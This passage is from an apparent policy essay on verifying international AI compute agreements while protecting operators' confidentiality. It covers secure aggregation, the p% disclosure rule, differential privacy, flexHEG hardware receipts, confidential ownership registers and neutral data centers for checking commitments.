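Repeating the test with one record removed each time would show which records add new information and which repeat the others. The organisers should also include reports from a site that isn't on anyone's list, and let observers answer "none of these".

Observers should give a probability for every site as well as a best guess. The organisers can then score each answer as $-\log_2 p$, where $p is the probability that the observer gave to the true site. Lower scores are better, and with 16 sites, an observer who knows nothing scores 4 bits. In the earlier example with the mistaken press release, both observers name the wrong site, so counting right answers would rate them equally. Under the logarithmic score, the observer who counted the press release once gets 1.8 bits, and the one who counted it three times gets 3.2 bits.

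The observers should finalize their methods using one period of reports and be tested on a later one. Otherwise they could mistake a chance pattern in the first period for a habit.

The small number of sites would also limit the test. If observers correctly named seven of ten sites, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 35 to 93 per cent. Collecting a thousand reports from each site would barely narrow that range, because reports from the same site share its patterns.

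A simulation could include hundreds of sites, but its designers would have to choose the operators' habits. They would probably include daily schedules and firmware updates, but would be unlikely to think of anything as odd as depositing 249.9999 coins and withdrawing 250.0001. At least some of the reports therefore need to come from real clusters.

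## What can still be protected when there are few operators

Even if a test like that found that observers could usually name the sender of a report, operators that lost their anonymity could still keep what they are doing confidential. A company that files a tax return isn't anonymous to the tax office, but its competitors don't see the figures.

Operators could therefore report under their own names while the verifier sees only their total, or only whether they kept to a limit.

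### A sum of hidden figures

Secure aggregation lets a verifier learn the sum of several figures without seeing any of them. In the basic method of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each pair of contributors agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked figure is equally likely to be any number below the limit. When the verifier adds up the masked figures, the masks cancel, leaving the sum of the original figures.

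The table shows three large sites with invented masks and a limit of 10,000. Capacities are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Site | True figure | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475 | +6,431 and +2,908 | 814 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019 | −6,431 and +7,754 | 2,342 |
| New Carlisle | 818 | −2,908 and −7,754 | 156 |
| Sum | 3,312 | 0 | 3,312 |

The verifier learns the total and which three companies took part, but not how much each of them has.

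In a pool of two, each operator can subtract its own figure from the sum to get the other's, despite the masks. If Colossus 2 and Abilene were the only sites, SpaceXAI could subtract its own 1,475 from the sum of 2,494 to get Oracle's 1,019. *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) proves that an attacker who controls up to $C-2$ of $C$ contributors learns only the sum of the others' figures. With two contributors, $C-2$ is zero, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who is one of them.

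If a site goes offline after agreeing its masks, the masks no longer cancel, so the remaining sites have to leave them out. The verifier tells them who has dropped out, and it can lie. In the simplest version of the method, if the verifier told Amazon that everyone else had dropped out, Amazon would send its true figure unmasked. To guard against this, operators would need to require a minimum number of participants and compare the verifier's lists of dropouts.

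The masks also hide false figures. Oracle could enter 900 instead of 1,019, and the verifier would see only a slightly lower total. To prevent this, a device that both sides trust would have to check the chips' signatures at each site before it masked the count.

### Totals that statistical offices withhold

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes totals from companies' survey answers and has to avoid revealing the answers themselves. Its 2003 policy for electric-power tables, on GovInfo, treats a figure as sensitive if someone could use it to closely estimate what one company reported. Kinyon (2024), in *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews*, gives the agency's main test for this, the p% rule. If $T$ is the total and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe to publish when

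$$T - C_1 - C_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,C_1$$

The rule protects the largest contributor from the second largest, who can subtract its own figure from the total. Suppose three sites contribute 1,475, 1,019 and 100, for a total of 2,594. The owner of the second site subtracts 1,019 and knows that the largest site has at most 1,575. That is only 6.8 per cent above the truth, so the total fails the rule at $p = 10$. (The 10 is for illustration. EIA's own value depends on the survey, and EIA keeps it secret.)

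Epoch's five largest sites pass easily. The three smallest of the five have a combined capacity of 2,357, about 160 per cent of Colossus 2's. If Oracle subtracted Abilene's capacity from the total, it would know only that Colossus 2 had at most 3,832, or 2.6 times its true capacity.

But Oracle can also look up estimates of the other three sites. If each estimate were within 5 per cent of the truth, Oracle could subtract them as well and find Colossus 2's capacity to within 8 per cent, which is closer than the rule allows at $p = 10$. Public estimates are less accurate. If they were all off by Epoch's full factor of 1.4 in the same direction, Oracle could be wrong by as much as 64 per cent. A vendor with sales records would have much more accurate estimates. The p% rule can therefore approve a total that is unsafe to publish when outsiders already know a lot about each company.

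Withholding one figure is often not enough to protect it. If a table gives the total for three regions but withholds one region's figure, anyone can recover that figure by subtraction. The agency then has to withhold a second region's figure, even if that one is safe by itself. Kinyon says EIA generally relies on computer programs to choose these additional figures, because the problem is difficult in large tables.

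Data centers have already caused such a gap. The UK government's *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain 2020 to 2024* reports that data centers used 0.4 terawatt-hours in the South West and Wales, and 0.3 in the East of England. It doesn't break those areas down further because very few data centers were operating there by 2024. This is closer to a threshold rule, which requires a minimum number of contributors, than to the p% rule. Yet it also reports a fivefold increase in a single London borough, Hillingdon. *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026), from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, gives national figures, which rose from 291 gigawatt-hours in the first quarter of 2015 to 1,991 in the last quarter of 2025.

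A survey can lose much of its value if the industry it covers becomes concentrated. EIA suspended three petroleum surveys partly because consolidation had left fewer independent companies and increasingly forced it to withhold state figures. A survey of AI computing capacity would have this problem from the start, since five companies own most of that capacity.

### Noise that could hide a site

Instead of withholding a total, a verifier could publish an inaccurate one. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a way to decide how inaccurate it should be. It compares the results that could come out if a given site took part with those that could come out if it didn't. For every possible result,

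$$P(\text{result with the site}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result without it})$$

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is 2.7, so an observer who thought a site was equally likely to be in or out could become at most 73 per cent sure.

The usual method for a sum is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its scale $b$ depends on the most that one contributor could add to the sum, $\Delta$:

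$$b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2}\,b$$

Hiding whether a site of up to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents took part, at $\varepsilon = 1$, requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1 million to the published total. That is 43 per cent of the 4.85 million H100-equivalents at the five largest sites. One published total in twenty would be off by more than 4.4 million.

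The verifier could reduce the noise to 5 per cent of the total by setting $\varepsilon$ to 8.6, but some results could then be 5,400 times as likely with the site as without it, which is hardly any protection. More contributors would be better. With $N$ contributors of equal size and $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}/N$ of the total, which is 28 per cent for five sites, 1.4 per cent for 99, and negligible for a survey of a million people.

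As Kinyon describes, noise also suits business statistics poorly because a few companies are usually much larger than the rest, and because it can obscure changes since the last survey, which users often want to see. Still, the US Census Bureau has decided to use a related kind of noise for the 2026 survey of manufacturers' energy use, and EIA would like to study the effects further.

The protection weakens when the verifier publishes more often. If it added fresh noise to the same total every day, anyone could average a hundred days of published figures and reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 2.1 million to 209,000.

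However, Colossus 2 is publicly known, so its owner may want to hide only recent growth. Hiding a change of up to 50,000 H100-equivalents at $\varepsilon = 1$ takes noise with a standard deviation of about 71,000, or 1.5 per cent of the total, which is far more practical than hiding the whole site. But if the verifier also saw only the noisy total, it couldn't reliably detect that 50,000 H100-equivalents were missing.

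If the verifier adds noise to the total before publishing it, operators have to trust it with the exact figure. In *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), each contributor instead adds some noise to its own figure before secure aggregation masks it, so the verifier never receives an exact total. With few contributors, each one's share of the noise has to be large, because every contributor knows its own noise and can subtract it from the total.

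### A yes or no instead of a number

If an agreement only sets a limit, the verifier could publish whether the operators kept to it. Suppose the limit is 10 million H100-equivalents and everyone was already 99 per cent sure the total was below it. The answer would then give 0.08 bits of information on average.

This works only if the verifier can't keep changing the limit. If it could ask about 5 million, then 2.5 million or 7.5 million depending on the answer, and keep halving the range, ten answers would reveal the total to within 10,000. The operators should therefore fix the question in advance.

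An exact answer can still reveal that one site took part. Without Colossus 2, the five-site total would be 3.4 million instead of 4.85 million, so under a limit of 4 million the answer would depend on whether Colossus 2 was included. Adding the Laplace noise from the earlier example before comparing the total with the limit would prevent this, but it would also cause false alarms. The noisy total would exceed a limit of 10 million in 1.5 per cent of cases and a limit of 5 million in 45 per cent. A noisy answer is therefore useful only when the operators' total is well below the limit.

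If the group as a whole fails, the verifier doesn't know which operator to investigate. With two operators, the honest one knows the other is responsible but may have trouble proving it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could produce such a verdict about a training run. Its design, flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in or out. Suppose three of these devices contribute $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ operations to training a model. Each issues a signed receipt. The second processors combine the receipts into a statement that training took $X + Y + Z$ operations, then use that to produce a statement that it took fewer than $L$. The verifier needs only the last statement.

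It is harder to prove that a large training run did not happen. Petrie and colleagues suggest collecting receipts for everything a data center did and checking that they add up to its total capacity. The verifier also needs to know that no chips are missing, because an anonymous site could leave some of its chips out of both the receipts and the capacity, and the figures would still match.

### Names for the verifier only

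Operators could give their names to the verifier, which would promise to keep them secret. The main argument for this is that the largest operators would lose little anonymity, because observers can often identify them anyway. The verifier would gain a lot, because it could inspect a site whose receipts were 1 per cent short and interview its staff.

The history of flexHEG supports this position. David Dalrymple's original idea was that chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect every violation because, for example, malicious intent isn't visible in a computation. Complete trust in new, untested hardware would also be unjustified. Inspectors would therefore sometimes have to visit, which would require a register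 of owners and locations.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also propose requiring organisations to declare which large clusters they own and use. They argue that ownership is less sensitive than use, because a list of data centers doesn't directly help a competitor build a better model. A state might use the list to choose military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

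The legal promise would need careful wording. Kinyon describes two kinds of protection for survey data at EIA. Ten surveys fall under a law that allows only statistical uses and sets no end date for confidentiality. Almost forty others are partly exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the agency may use the exempt data for other purposes, and the protection can expire. A verifier that exists to catch violations couldn't promise to use its data only for statistics, so it would need a rule that let it act against a violator without exposing everyone else.

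The strongest objection is that a promise of confidentiality can fail. The verifier's staff could leak the register, a rival could steal it, or a later government could publish it. Export licences are confidential too, but a US congressional committee released records of approvals for hundreds of thousands of chips. A stolen register would also be more useful to whoever took it if the verifier stored dates and chip counts with it.

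The danger may be greater for states. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would disclose information about his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against him. They expect militaries to resist revealing where their chips are, while businesses may mind much less.

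A trusted verifier could also misuse its power. In one version of flexHEG, chips switch to a restricted mode unless they can confirm their location with a trusted server. Petrie and colleagues warn that the authority behind that server could shut down a particular chip by refusing to answer it. They suggest letting chips use servers from several states and requiring several states to approve the rules. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing and have several parties approve any enforcement. These measures make this power harder to abuse, but they don't stop anyone from copying a register. If the verifier has no reason to keep old records, deleting them would limit what a thief could take.

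### Anonymous signatures as one layer

Anonymous signatures could still be useful alongside other protections. They protect against an observer who has the reports but not the metadata. If the verifier discarded addresses and exact arrival times, a thief who stole its archive couldn't use the signatures to follow one chip from year to year. Small operators would benefit most, because many of them look alike.

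Anonymity could also prevent selective treatment. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact the location server anonymously, so that its owner wouldn't know which chip to ignore. With only a few large sites, however, a chip's network address might still reveal its operator, and using a relay to hide the address would interfere with the location check. Petrie and colleagues also note that the authority could refuse to answer anyone who remained anonymous.

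One objection to anonymous signatures is that a large operator might assume they are enough to make it anonymous and take fewer precautions elsewhere. Another is that the small operators they would protect best may not have to report at all. Baker and colleagues consider only clusters with thousands of chips or more, and say it may be practical to start with clusters of hundreds of thousands.

But an operator might have to prove that it qualified for such an exemption. Petrie and colleagues suggest that small clusters could run under basic rules if their hardware confirmed that they were small and had a limited connection to other machines. An anonymous signature would work well for this confirmation, since a statement that a cluster is below a limit reveals little about who made it.

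### A known sender with hidden work

The third position is to stop hiding who is reporting and focus on hiding models, data and code, even from the verifier. An operator has more to lose from a copied model than from a rival learning that its well-known data center has sent a report.

Large leaks are also easier to prevent than small ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests on a company's secret data could return only a pass or a fail. If a dishonest verifier designed its tests so that each answer revealed one bit of the secret, seven answers would be enough to identify one site among 99. Extracting a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take 8 trillion answers, or about 250,000 years at one per second.

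Harack and colleagues outline how such a system could check a data center's work:

1. Security features in the chips, or devices on the network, produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data in use. A commitment is a short string that fixes what the data are without revealing them.
2. The operator gives the commitments to the verifier and keeps the data.
3. When the verifier wants to check something, the operator sends the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and secured together.
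4. Computers there check that the data match the commitment and run the verifier's tests.
5. Only the results leave.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls the space around them. The operator watches what leaves, searches people for storage devices, and may need to shield the room against radio signals. This is part of a plan with six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

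| Proposal | What it keeps confidential | What the verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| flexHEG, from Petrie and colleagues | Exact amounts of computing and details of models and data | Claims such as "fewer than $L$ operations"; in early versions, probably also owners and locations |
| Six layers, from Baker and colleagues | Model weights, data and code | Who owns large clusters, and whether their declared uses pass the tests |
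| Neutral data center, from Harack and colleagues | The data and code behind the commitments, and perhaps where military hardware is | Commitments and test results |

Harack and colleagues hope to keep military locations secret by building data centers into containers. Inspectors could check and seal a container, and the military could then move it somewhere undisclosed. The verifier would know who owned the chips but not where they were.

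None of the three proposals is ready for use between rival states. Harack and colleagues think rules for data centers could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to get around the chip features and external devices until research progresses substantially. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. These vulnerabilities are the best argument against relying only on hiding the work. If that protection failed, the operator could lose the model, whereas a failure of anonymity would reveal only the operator's name. The neutral data center would also be an obvious target for spies.

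Metadata can reveal what a company is doing even when the verifier already knows who it is. If the company sent a commitment only when it started a training run, the verifier could count its runs. Sending equal-sized commitments at a constant rate would hide the pattern of the company's work, though not its name. Unlike a mix, this would protect the company even if no other operator took part.
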